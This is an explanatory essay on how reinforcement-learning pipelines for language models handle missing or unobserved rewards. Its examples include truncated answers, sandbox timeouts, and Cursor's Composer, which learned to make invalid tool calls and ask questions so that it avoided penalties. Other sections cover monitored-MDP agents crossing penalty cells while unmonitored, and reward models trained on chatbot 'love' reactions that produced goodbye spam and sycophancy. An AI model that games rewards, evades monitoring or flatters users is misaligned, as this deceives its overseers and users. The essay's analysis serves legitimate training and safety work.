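Hugging Face's trainer lets developers write their own reward functions, and a function can return None, Python's marker for "no value". According to the documentation, the trainer will "ignore" these rewards. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the source code, shows what this means in practice:

1. The trainer replaces each None with NaN, a special value that stands for "not a number".
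2. For each answer, it adds up the scores from all the reward functions and skips any NaN.
3. If every function returned None, there is nothing to add, so the total is 0. The trainer logs a warning and continues.
4. It includes that 0 in the group's mean.

The trainer ignores missing values when it adds up an answer's scores, but it keeps the answer. An answer that no function could score therefore gets an imputed zero, as in the first row of the four-answer table.

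This design works well for training on several kinds of task at once, which is the purpose the documentation describes. A function that grades mathematics returns None for every answer to a programming prompt. All the answers in the group lack the same score, so the comparison between them stays fair.

Problems arise when only some answers to a prompt are missing a score. Suppose one function gives 1 for a correct result and another calls a judge that adds up to 1 for clear writing. A correct, clear answer might get 1.8. If the call to the judge times out for an equally good answer, that answer gets only 1 and looks much worse. If the judge instead gives −1 for unsafe code and 0 otherwise, a timeout can make the score too high, because unsafe code gets no penalty and counts as safe.

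The trainer's "normalize_then_sum" option avoids this. It compares each function's scores within the group before adding them, and calculates the mean only from existing scores. An answer with a missing score gets the group's average for that function. With a single reward function, an unscored answer has an advantage of 0, which is almost the same as dropping it. Hugging Face recommends the option for combining several rewards, but the default still adds the scores first.

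A developer can detect missing rewards by comparing two kinds of average in the training log. The average for each reward function skips missing scores, while the overall average counts an answer with no scores as 0. In the four-answer example, these averages are 0.33 and 0.25. If a run has only one reward function, with a weight of 1, any gap between the two averages means that some scores are missing.

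A mistake in the documentation's own example of training on several tasks shows how easily this can happen. The dataset has two mathematics prompts and two programming prompts. The programming prompts have the label "code", but the function that should grade them checks for "coding", so it returns None for every answer. The mathematics function also returns None for answers to the programming prompts, which leaves them without a score. Anyone who copied the example would train a model on mathematics alone.

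That run wouldn't crash. The trainer would log a warning with one of the affected prompts and count the programming groups among those with identical rewards. The documentation says identical rewards suggest that the answers to a prompt are either all correct or all incorrect, so a developer might conclude that the programming problems were too hard.

### Unreadable answers and unreadable references

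A grader for mathematics usually has to find the final result in a long piece of text, so developers tell the model to put it in a marked box. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way in *PAEC*. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct result and a separate 0.05 for ending with a box, whatever the box contained.

The bonus encourages the model to write readable answers, but it also gives an unreadable answer a lower reward than a wrong one. If three answers to a hard problem are wrong but readable and a fourth has no box, the rewards are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0. The fourth answer is only 0.0375 below the mean, but dividing by the standard deviation of 0.025 gives it a scaled advantage of −1.5, so a bonus of 0.05 produces a full-sized training signal. A correct answer without a box would get the same −1.5.

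Hugging Face also lets developers divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, an approach it credits to the 2025 paper *Tricks or Traps?*. If half the answers in the batch are correct, that standard deviation is about 0.5, and the fourth answer's advantage is only −0.075.

Yang and colleagues tested the trained models with two measures that treated unreadable answers differently. The first was the average accuracy over many attempts at each problem, which counted unreadable answers as wrong. The second took the most common result among the attempts and ignored unreadable answers unless all of them were unreadable. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and three are right, one is wrong and four are unreadable, its average accuracy is 37.5%, but its most common readable result is right.

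Sometimes an unreadable answer gets a numerical score instead of no score. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a task where the model draws a box around an object in a picture. The reward is the area where the model's box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If the model gives the corners in the wrong order, the width is negative, and a formula that doesn't handle this case returns a meaningless reward. Verma's grader replaces negative widths and heights with zero, so a malformed box gets a reward of zero.

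A reference solution that the grader can't parse affects all the answers to a prompt equally. The built-in accuracy check in Hugging Face's library returns None in this case. If it is the only reward function, every answer gets 0, and the prompt wastes computation but does no other harm. If a format bonus is also active, it becomes the only reward for that prompt, so the model learns to format its answer box correctly regardless of what is in it.

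Developers can remove many prompts with broken reference answers before training. He et al. discarded every problem that the starting model always got wrong. This filter should catch most broken references, because they normally make a problem look impossible, but it also removes valid problems that are too hard for the starting model.

He and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping doubtful references in the data. They had excluded some hard problems because the solution supplied with the problem might not match the extracted result, and in one run they put these back. The model learned slightly more slowly at first, but the difference over the first 900 training steps was negligible. They suggest that training can tolerate a small number of wrong references, though the test doesn't show how many.

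Programming problems are scored with test cases instead of a reference answer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* that incorrect tests can reject good code and overly simple tests can accept bad code. A missing test is therefore harder to notice than a missing reference answer. If the test that would have exposed a bug is missing, the program passes and the log shows an ordinary reward of 1.

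### When the grader or sandbox fails

A model's program may time out in a sandbox because it contains an endless loop, in which case 0 is the right reward. But a correct program can also time out and get 0 if the machine is overloaded. A developer can estimate how often this happens by running known correct programs in the same sandbox and counting how many time out.

Random failures recorded as 0 don't change how policies rank, but the proportion of wrong penalties grows as the model improves. If the sandbox fails on 5% of answers and the model gets 80% of problems right, 24% of its answers get a 0, and about a sixth of those are correct. At 95% accuracy, only about 10% of answers get a 0, but about half of those are correct, and learning slows because the signal is so noisy.

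If scoring fails more often on better answers, worse answers can earn a higher average reward. Suppose a model can write thorough programs, which are correct 90% of the time, or quick ones, which are correct 80% of the time. The sandbox times out on 20% of the thorough programs and 2% of the quick ones, whether or not they are correct. If a correct program earns 1 and a wrong or timed-out one earns 0, the average rewards are 0.72 for thorough programs and 0.78 for quick ones, so training would favour the quick programs.

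In Hugging Face's trainer, an error inside a reward function stops the run unless the function catches it. Stopping the run ensures that nobody overlooks the problem. But long training runs are expensive, so developers have a strong reason to catch the error, and they then have to choose a value to return. Returning 0 labels the answer as a failure on the usual 0-to-1 scale. Returning None has the same effect under the default settings if no other function scores the answer, but the trainer logs a warning.

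The trainer handles crashes differently when they happen before grading. It can train agents, which are models that use tools such as a search engine over several steps before they answer. If a tool crashes, the trainer gives the model the error message in place of the tool's output and lets it continue. The reward function scores the final answer as usual, so a model that couldn't search may get a 0 for a wrong answer caused by the crash.

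It isn't clear that such a run should count as missing feedback. Tools also fail when people use the finished model, so learning to handle error messages is useful. But if the crash happened only because the training machines were overloaded, the 0 penalizes sensible steps for a problem users would never encounter. The trainer logs the proportion of tool calls that fail, so developers can at least see whether failures are common.

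A tool can also return so much text that the conversation exceeds the model's maximum length. The trainer normally excludes tool output from the loss because the model didn't write it. But when the output overflows, the code cuts it at the length limit and marks the part it keeps as the model's own text. Unless the developer masks truncated answers, training then adjusts the probability of words that came from the tool. Verma warns against this kind of error because it trains a model on text the model didn't control.

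### Truncated answers in Skywork-OR1

The best evidence on unscored answers concerns limits on answer length. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before stating a result, and generating long answers is the slowest part of their training. Developers therefore often start with a short limit and raise it later.

He and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, its adjustable numbers, this way. In the first stage, they limited answers to about 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At the start of training, about 40% of answers were cut off and got a reward of 0, though some would have been correct if the model had finished them.

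Training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps, but the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply. The explanation is that the average reward for a prompt is a product:

average reward = p × a,

where p is the chance that the model finishes within the limit and a is its accuracy when it finishes. Training can raise the product by increasing either number. If p is 0.6 and a is 0.7, the average reward is 0.42. If p rises to 0.9 while a falls to 0.6, the reward rises to 0.54, although the finished answers have become worse. The model in the experiment first learned to finish more often, and the accuracy of finished answers began a slow recovery only after about step 100.

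He and colleagues wanted training to concentrate on accuracy, so they compared three ways of handling truncated answers. Each group had 16 answers.

| Treatment of truncated answers | Share of answers truncated | Accuracy of finished answers | Accuracy over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, with a reward of 0 | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Counted as 0 in the group's mean, then dropped | Between the other two | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
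| Dropped before calculating the mean | Rose steadily | Rose | Fell |

Dropping truncated answers before calculating the mean had the intended effect on finished answers, but the model finished fewer answers and its overall accuracy fell. He et al. describe this as apparent reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the task better.

Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem go smoothly and are correct 90% of the time, while the other half run into trouble and are correct only 20% of the time. If the model finishes every attempt, its accuracy is 55%. If it keeps checking the troubled attempts until it reaches the length limit, 90% of its finished answers are correct, but only 45% of all its attempts are. When truncated answers are left out of the loss, the model is penalized for giving a wrong answer but not for failing to finish.

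The product formula also explains why the other form of dropping gave intermediate results. A small change in the policy changes the average reward by

p × (change in a) + a × (change in p).

Keeping truncated answers at 0 trains on both terms. Dropping them before calculating the mean removes the second term completely, so nothing in the training signal directly encourages the model to finish. If truncated answers still count as 0 in the mean, finished answers are compared with a lower baseline, which gives them some credit just for being finished. In a large group, and ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the second term then becomes

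(1 − p) × a × (change in p).

When 40% of answers are truncated, 1 − p is 0.4, so the pressure to finish is 40% as strong as it would be without dropping. It weakens as truncation becomes rarer.

The masking option in Hugging Face's trainer removes truncated answers from the loss but still counts their rewards in the group's mean. A developer who turns it on expecting the trainer to ignore truncated answers entirely will therefore still get some pressure toward shorter answers.

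### Did the false zeros do lasting damage?

He and colleagues tested the models from all three runs on 30 competition problems from 2024, with different length limits. At a limit of about 32,000 tokens, where truncation is rare, all three were equally accurate. The improvement in finished answers from dropping truncated ones had disappeared. He and colleagues suggest that the growing number of truncated answers had left too little data in each batch.

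The zeros mainly made the model more concise. In the version He and colleagues went on to develop, the average answer on the competition problems shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 during the first stage, while accuracy at the 32,000-token limit stayed about the same. When they later raised the training limit, answers became longer and more accurate. They therefore kept truncated answers in the loss, with a reward of 0, for their final models.

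A second experiment also suggests that the early zeros did little lasting harm. One run had a limit of about 16,000 tokens throughout. Another started at 8,000 and switched to 16,000 after 540 steps. Both reached about 60% on the competition problems, and the second run took roughly 100 fewer hours of training over 1,000 steps.

These results come from one family of models and one kind of task, and 30 problems are too few to reveal small differences. The comparison of the three treatments also covers only the first stage. A model trained without the false zeros might have learned more once the limit rose.

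### Why other teams reached different conclusions

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found clear benefits from dropping truncated answers at limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The benefits shrank at 24,000, and at 32,000 dropping them could make the model worse. They concluded that developers should drop truncated answers early in training and penalize them later. An earlier system, DAPO, had also done better without a penalty for truncation. Hugging Face cites DAPO when recommending dropping truncated answers as good practice, but leaves the option off by default.

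In one of Verma's training runs, by contrast, masking removed so many answers that the model stopped learning, because most answers were legitimately long and reached the length limit. The cause was not visible in the loss. Verma solved the problem by raising the limit and advises using masking only when truncation is rare. This advice conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that masking is most useful at short limits, where truncation is probably most common.

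What the truncated answers would have scored if finished explains much of the disagreement. At 8,000 tokens, many of them are probably sound answers to hard problems. If half would have been correct, half of the zeros are wrong. An answer still unfinished at 32,000 tokens is more likely to be making no progress. If only 5% of those would have been correct, 0 is nearly always the right label, and dropping these answers removes a deserved penalty. This would explain the pattern Liu and colleagues found.

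A developer can estimate what proportion of truncated answers would have been correct by letting the model finish a random sample of them and grading the results. This takes extra computation only for the sample.

The number of answers left after masking also matters. If the trainer drops truncated answers before calculating the mean, a group needs at least two finished answers for any comparison to be possible. With groups of eight, fewer than 1% have too few finished answers when 40% of answers are truncated, but about half do when 80% are truncated. Doubling the group size to 16 lowers that last figure to 14%. Liu and colleagues trained on 128 prompts at a time with 8 or 16 answers each, so they could discard many answers and still have hundreds left. Verma used one or a few graphics processors, which usually means much smaller batches.

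However, Verma's case is only weak evidence about masking, because the account doesn't include the truncation rate or a controlled comparison. Verma's explanation is that too few answers survived in each group for them to differ from one another. But the setting has the same name as one in Hugging Face's trainer, where a single correct answer among truncated ones would still get a positive advantage. If Verma used that trainer, the more likely cause is that too little text remained in the loss.

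None of this explains why He and colleagues saw no lasting benefit from dropping answers at 8,000 tokens when Liu and colleagues did. The two teams started from different models. They may also have dropped answers in different ways, which made a large difference in He and colleagues' own tests.

Developers also have to decide whether the length limit is part of the task, as they do with a robot's time limit. A model that must answer quickly or with little computation should learn to finish within the limit, so an unfinished answer is a real failure and its score of 0 is valid feedback. If the limit exists only to save computation during training, the zeros teach the model an unintended preference for short answers.

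That preference can develop even when few answers are truncated. Yang and colleagues set a limit of 3,072 tokens because they had limited computing power. The limit truncated about a tenth of answers at first, but that share fell quickly as the model adapted. They acknowledge that the limit may have discouraged long answers and that models which rely on longer reasoning might do better with a higher limit. The limit may therefore still matter after the truncation rate falls, because the model may have stopped using the kinds of reasoning that don't fit.

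## Can a model learn to make its own feedback go missing?

In most cases so far, a user, a grader or a clock determines which samples lose their feedback. The model's own behaviour can also determine this, as when a long answer runs into the length limit. The probability that a sample loses its feedback then depends on the policy, which training changes. If a missing score is treated as better than a bad one, training can make the model produce more samples without scores.

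### Composer's broken tool calls

The clearest published example comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its coding agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands for programmers. In a March 2026 company post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains the agent on real users' reactions. Cursor deploys a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor deploys it and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

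Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are text in a fixed format that the editor's software can carry out. Cursor originally discarded samples that contained invalid calls. Because those samples never received a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the samples and counting them as negative.

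Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training can produce the habit without any planning by the model.

### Why dropping a failure rewards it

Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task. An attempt is worth

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

on average, so training makes attempts less likely. A broken call leads to a dropped sample, which exerts no push in either direction. But the probabilities of the model's options must add up to 1, so if its only other option is a broken call, the probability that attempts lose goes there.

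A formula shows how strong the effect is. Let q be the probability that the model attempts the task, R the average reward of an attempt, and b the baseline, which is 0 if there is none. In the simplest training method, the push toward attempting is proportional to

- q(1 − q) × (R − b), if the pipeline drops broken calls;
- q(1 − q) × (R − reward of a broken call), if it keeps them.

Dropping broken calls therefore has the same average effect as giving them a reward equal to the baseline. Without a baseline, dropping a sample is like giving it a reward of zero, which is better than −0.6. The model would learn to attempt only tasks on which it succeeds more than half the time.

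The table applies the formula to the task with a 20% chance of success, leaving out the factor q(1 − q).

| Rewards for success and failure | Broken calls | Baseline | Push toward attempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | Dropped | None | −0.6 |
| 1 and 0 | Dropped | None | +0.2 |
| 1 and 0 | Dropped | 0.5, the mean of the surviving samples | −0.3 |
| +1 and −1 | Counted as −1 | Any | +0.4 |

With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the model has no incentive to make its feedback go missing, because an attempt is never worth less than zero. The incentive returns if the baseline is calculated only over samples that have a reward. Suppose half the tasks in a batch are easy, with an 80% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The mean reward is 0.5, so attempts at hard tasks have an average advantage of −0.3. As broken calls replace those attempts, easy tasks make up more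 of the samples with rewards, and the baseline rises toward 0.8. The average advantage of a hard attempt then falls toward −0.6. Out of 100 tasks, the model would eventually solve 40 instead of 50, while its recorded success rate rose from 50% to 80%.

Comparing several attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, removes some of this pressure. The advantages of the remaining attempts add up to zero, so together they neither encourage nor discourage attempting the task. The pressure returns if the model can recognize partway through that an attempt is going badly, which may be why He and colleagues' model finished fewer answers when they dropped truncated ones. Cursor keeps overlong attempts in the loss when it trains on simulated tasks, and according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), masking them did not help in small tests. In live use, a request normally gets only one response,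 so there are no other attempts to compare it with.

The factor q(1 − q) affects how soon anyone notices the problem. It is about 0.01 when broken calls make up 1% of responses to hard tasks and 0.25 when they make up half, so the push is about 25 times as strong at half as at 1%. The habit can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

The last row of the table shows Cursor's fix. An attempt is still worth −0.6, but the broken call is now worth −1, so attempting is better whenever it has any chance of success.

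Cursor did not publish its reward function, any baseline, or how often broken calls occurred before and after the fix, so readers can't tell how large the problem was. In a test on users, live training increased the rate at which Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Those figures measure the whole method and don't isolate the effect of the fix.

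Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder for a model to get away with in live training than in simulations, because real users are less forgiving. The broken calls show a limit to this argument. Users could see that Composer had not done the task, but their reactions couldn't affect training once the pipeline had discarded the sample.

### Questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to avoid penalties without breaking anything, by asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be punished for code it didn't write.

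Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of what Cursor calls a "quirk" in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward. It did not explain the quirk or the modification.

Such a reward is hard to design. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. Asking then earns more on average than editing whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being good, even if the answer wouldn't help. Penalizing every question would instead lead the model to make edits when it should ask.

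One possible remedy is to credit the question for the edit that follows. If the model has a 40% chance of making a good edit now, that edit is worth −0.2 on average. If the user's answer raises the chance to 80%, the later edit is worth 0.6, so asking was useful. If the request was already clear, the chance stays at 40% and asking adds nothing. A small penalty for taking the user's time would then make asking worse than editing immediately.

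### When showing nothing is the right choice

Engineers can also choose a reward of zero for inaction on purpose. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model should sometimes show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate their method with these rewards:

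- 0.75 for an accepted suggestion
- −0.25 for a rejected suggestion
- 0 for showing nothing.

If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the best policy shows nothing below that point. More generally, rewards of 1 − t and −t would set the threshold at t. The effect of a zero depends on the other rewards, so rewards of +1 and −1 would put the threshold at 50%, and rewards of 1 and 0 would remove it.

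The arithmetic is the same as for Composer's broken calls, but the consequences for the user differ. A reward of zero is reasonable when a programmer sees no suggestion, because they just keep typing, but it is too high for a broken call, which leaves the programmer's task unfinished.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

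Cursor did not publish the accept rate itself. The reward it uses in practice also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. The comparison is between two models, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement.

A model gets no feedback on suggestions it withholds. If programmers became more willing to accept such a suggestion, training could pick up the change only if the model sometimes showed it. The training method allows for this because the model's choices are partly random, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. If a kind of suggestion were relevant to 1% of requests and the model showed it in only one of every 10,000 of those, users would still see it about 400 times a day.

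### Separating the reward from what the agent sees

Researchers at the University of Alberta have developed a framework that can represent a failure that happened but went unrecorded, which Composer's original pipeline could not do. The framework extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state.

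Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, add a monitor, a second process that determines whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor has its own states, such as on and off, and its own rewards, such as a charge for using it. When it hides a reward, the agent receives ⊥, the "unobserved" symbol from the first section. The agent's goal is to maximize

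the discounted sum of (environment reward + monitor reward),

and the environment reward counts whether or not the agent sees it. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, nobody scolds it, but the spill is just as bad.

Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path or by a shorter path that crosses a patch worth −10. It sees environment rewards only if it presses a button that turns monitoring on, and each monitored step subtracts 0.2 from its total. Both paths pass the button just before the goal. The values in the table are undiscounted.

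| Behaviour | Total if ⊥ counts as 0 | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path, monitoring off | 0 | 1 |
| Safe path, monitoring on for the last step | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Short path, monitoring on for the last step | 0.8 | −9.2 |

An agent that reads ⊥ as 0 can't distinguish the policies in the last two rows. Discounting favours the short path, which reaches the goal sooner, so the agent crosses the patch unmonitored and then accepts a penalty to see its reward at the goal. It assigns a value of 0 to the best policy, shown in the first row.

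Parisi and colleagues found the same behaviour in experiments on a grid of nine cells. In two of the three versions, the agent could take a penalty of 0.2 to see the reward for a single step. In the third, it had to use a button to see rewards. They ran each algorithm 100 times, and the table shows whether each algorithm learned the best policy.

| Treatment of ⊥ | Pay per step | Pay per step, with penalty cells | Button, with penalty cells |
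|---|---|---|---|
| Read as 0 | No | No | No |
| Dropped | No | No | No |
| Separate values for environment and monitor rewards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replaced by a reward model's prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the algorithm dropped unobserved steps, the agent accepted the penalty for monitoring on every step. In the button version, it moved at random whenever monitoring was off, because it had learned nothing about those situations. Dropping made this agent seek feedback, whereas it made Composer avoid it. This is probably because an action keeps its starting value when its samples are always dropped. The monitored route to the goal had a positive total reward, so it looked better than the untrained alternatives. Composer's attempts at hard tasks presumably had negative total rewards, so they looked worse.

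The successful reward model was a table of average observed rewards for each position and action. It used the same average whether monitoring was on or off, so a penalty seen once with monitoring on still counted later with monitoring off. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy under three conditions: the agent can get from any situation to any other, it can observe each reward in at least some circumstances, and the monitor never shows a false reward. Learning still takes longer than with full feedback. When rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast.

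### Paying to find out

A reward model can only learn from rewards that the agent observes. Many algorithms explore through optimism, giving every untried action a high value until experience lowers it. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling show this failing in their corridor, which has a coin at each end and a monitoring button that carries a penalty. The optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value and walks to the nearer one, which is the smaller. It doesn't press the button, because doing so appears to bring only a penalty, and so it doesn't see the coin's reward. Nothing corrects its estimate, and it keeps going back to the smaller coin.

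Their alternative sends the agent to whichever action it has tried least in each situation. It does so whenever

log(steps so far) / (number of times the agent has tried that action)

is above a threshold, and otherwise the agent follows its best current policy. To find its way, it learns a separate set of values that depend only on whether it reached its target, which it can always observe. Missing rewards therefore can't mislead its exploration.

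In tests with five kinds of monitor, only this method, out of six exploration methods, found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every environment. The optimistic method settled on worse policies even when half of the nonzero rewards were hidden at random. The environments were small enough for the algorithm to count every combination of situation and action, which is impossible for a language model.

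### Rewards that nobody can observe

If some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, no algorithm can be sure of finding the best policy, because which policy is best can depend on the hidden values. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) aim for the policy that would be best if every such reward had its lowest possible value. In their example, going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see which. The cautious choice is to go up, even if the treasure is there.

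The agent can't easily tell rewards that are impossible to observe from those it hasn't observed yet. If it's optimistic about unseen rewards, it will keep trying to observe the impossible ones forever, but if it's pessimistic from the start, it may never look for those it could find. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In one, the agent earns a bonus for observing new rewards, and the bonus shrinks as its attempts fail. In the other, it tries to do well while assuming the worst about any reward it has never seen. The share of episodes spent searching falls over time.

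In one test, an agent using the new algorithm learned to reach a treasure chest while avoiding cells whose rewards were permanently hidden, even when the monitor, once switched on, showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. An agent using the earlier exploration method kept entering those cells because nothing ever corrected its random initial estimates of their value. The new algorithm also did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks from the earlier work and about equally well on the other five. When it was given a description of how the monitor worked in advance, it needed about 30% less training in the 5% test.

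The hidden cells in that test had the lowest reward, −10, so pessimism was bound to be correct. If they had held high rewards, pessimism would have led the agent to earn less. Counting Composer's broken calls as failures is similarly cautious, but Cursor's engineers knew the calls were invalid and didn't have to guess.

A neural network can sometimes do better than assuming the worst, because it can apply what it has learned to similar situations. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2026), using a simulated robot that waters plants in a room with more than 10²¹ possible states. When the robot could choose to be monitored in exchange for a penalty, the algorithm with a reward model soon learned to stop using monitoring. An algorithm that treated a missing reward (⊥) as 0 used monitoring on every step, and one that dropped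 unobserved steps used it whenever the robot watered a plant.

In a second test, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. With a reward model, it watered plants about equally well in both halves. Then the researchers added cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus lost the robot a point, but it never saw that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. The reward model was almost perfectly accurate on the rewards the robot could see, so checking it against those would not have revealed the problem.

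Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried to reduce such errors by training 500 reward models and choosing a policy that did well under the most pessimistic of ten picked at random. In a room with several unfamiliar plants, the ordinary policy watered one of them most. The new policy watered that plant only about a fifth as often, and it still watered familiar plants. However, the robot in this test had seen the penalty for watering cacti in the left half of the room, so the test doesn't show whether the method would have prevented the earlier mistake. Training many models also takes a lot of computation, and if they all make the same wrong guess, the method won't detect the error.

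### Checks that the model can't avoid

A trainer can also decide which samples to check without letting the model influence the choice. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a language model on arithmetic using a reward model with an exploitable flaw. Training on that reward model alone reduced accuracy from 82% to 32%. When Wang also verified 5% of the responses and used the results in a doubly robust estimate of the reward, accuracy reached 98%, the same as with full verification.

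Like other propensity-weighted estimates, this one fails if some kind of response has no chance of being verified. If the pipeline discarded invalid responses before choosing which ones to verify, the model could still avoid the check by producing a broken call. The trainer therefore has to select from everything the model produces, including responses the rest of the pipeline can't process.

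## Can a reward model learn from users who mostly say nothing?

Checking a random share of answers costs money, while users' reactions are free, so a company with millions of users has a strong reason to train on reactions instead. But few users react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how often people put a heart, or "love" reaction, on a message from Meta's chatbot. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for chatbots in general. The table compares these with two rates from the first section.

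| Source of the data | Kind of feedback | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Cider Chat | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Meta's chatbot | Love reaction | 0.1% of messages |
| Ordinary chat logs | Positive written comment | 1.25% of user messages |
| Estimate cited by Chang and colleagues | Votes such as thumbs-up | 1–3% of users |

The voting rate depends on whether it is measured per conversation or per turn. Cider Chat's conversations averaged 5.7 turns, so the share of conversations with a vote is more than three times the share of turns with one.

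The people who react are not a random sample. Love reactions cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. *Who's in Charge?* warns that people may be more likely to rate Claude's answers when they found them notably helpful or notably bad. If so, the unrated answers are mostly middling, and a model trained only on ratings has few examples of them.

### Feedback in the next message

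Users who never press a feedback button may still give feedback in their messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled the user messages after the opening prompt in 109 conversations. They counted praise, corrections, rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. By this broad definition, more than half of these messages contained feedback.

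Software has to find the feedback in users' messages before a pipeline can use it. When Liu, Zhang and Choi used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for this task, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. In a pipeline that relies on such a classifier, feedback can be missing because the classifier overlooked it, even when the user gave it.

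Training on praise can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In logs from a site where people compare chatbots, many of the users who praised the model were trying to jailbreak it (get it to break its safety rules), and they used praise to encourage more rule-breaking. A policy trained to repeat praised answers would learn to comply with these users.

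Liu, Zhang and Choi therefore had a stronger model rewrite the answers that users had complained about, either from the original prompt alone or from the prompt and the complaint, and trained on the rewrites. Including the complaint helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on the longer and more complex tasks in WildBench.

One of their comparisons suggests why the gain was limited. A reward model preferred the complaint-based rewrite 19% of the time when it was given only the original prompt, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. Users often add a request in the complaint that was not in the prompt, so an answer that meets that request may be a worse answer to the prompt as written.

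### Training on love reactions

Han and colleagues give the best public account of what happens when a company trains on sparse reactions at scale. They chose love reactions partly because these correlated with users returning. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of loved messages was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

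The researchers then trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a message would get a heart. Messages with a heart were labeled 1 and all others 0, so silence was an implicit negative. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10%. This multiplies every message's odds of a heart by about 111, which raises the predicted probabilities but doesn't change how the messages rank.

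The reward model can still rank responses in the wrong order, because it learns how likely a response is to get a heart rather than how likely it is to satisfy the user. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Suppose a farewell pleases 40% of users, and 0.3% of those leave a heart, while a useful answer in mid-conversation pleases 80%, and 0.1% of those leave one. The farewell gets a heart 0.12% of the time and the useful answer 0.08%, so the reward model scores the farewell higher.

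In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on hearts, and then tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Messages containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
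|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful in tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users already gave them most often.

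The live gain is real but small in absolute terms. A 28% increase takes the rate from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. More importantly, the test counted the same reaction the models were trained on, so it can't show whether the other 99.9% of messages got better. The lower helpfulness scores suggest some got worse.

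The reward model also scored valid refusals too low, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward. To stop the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the episode in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

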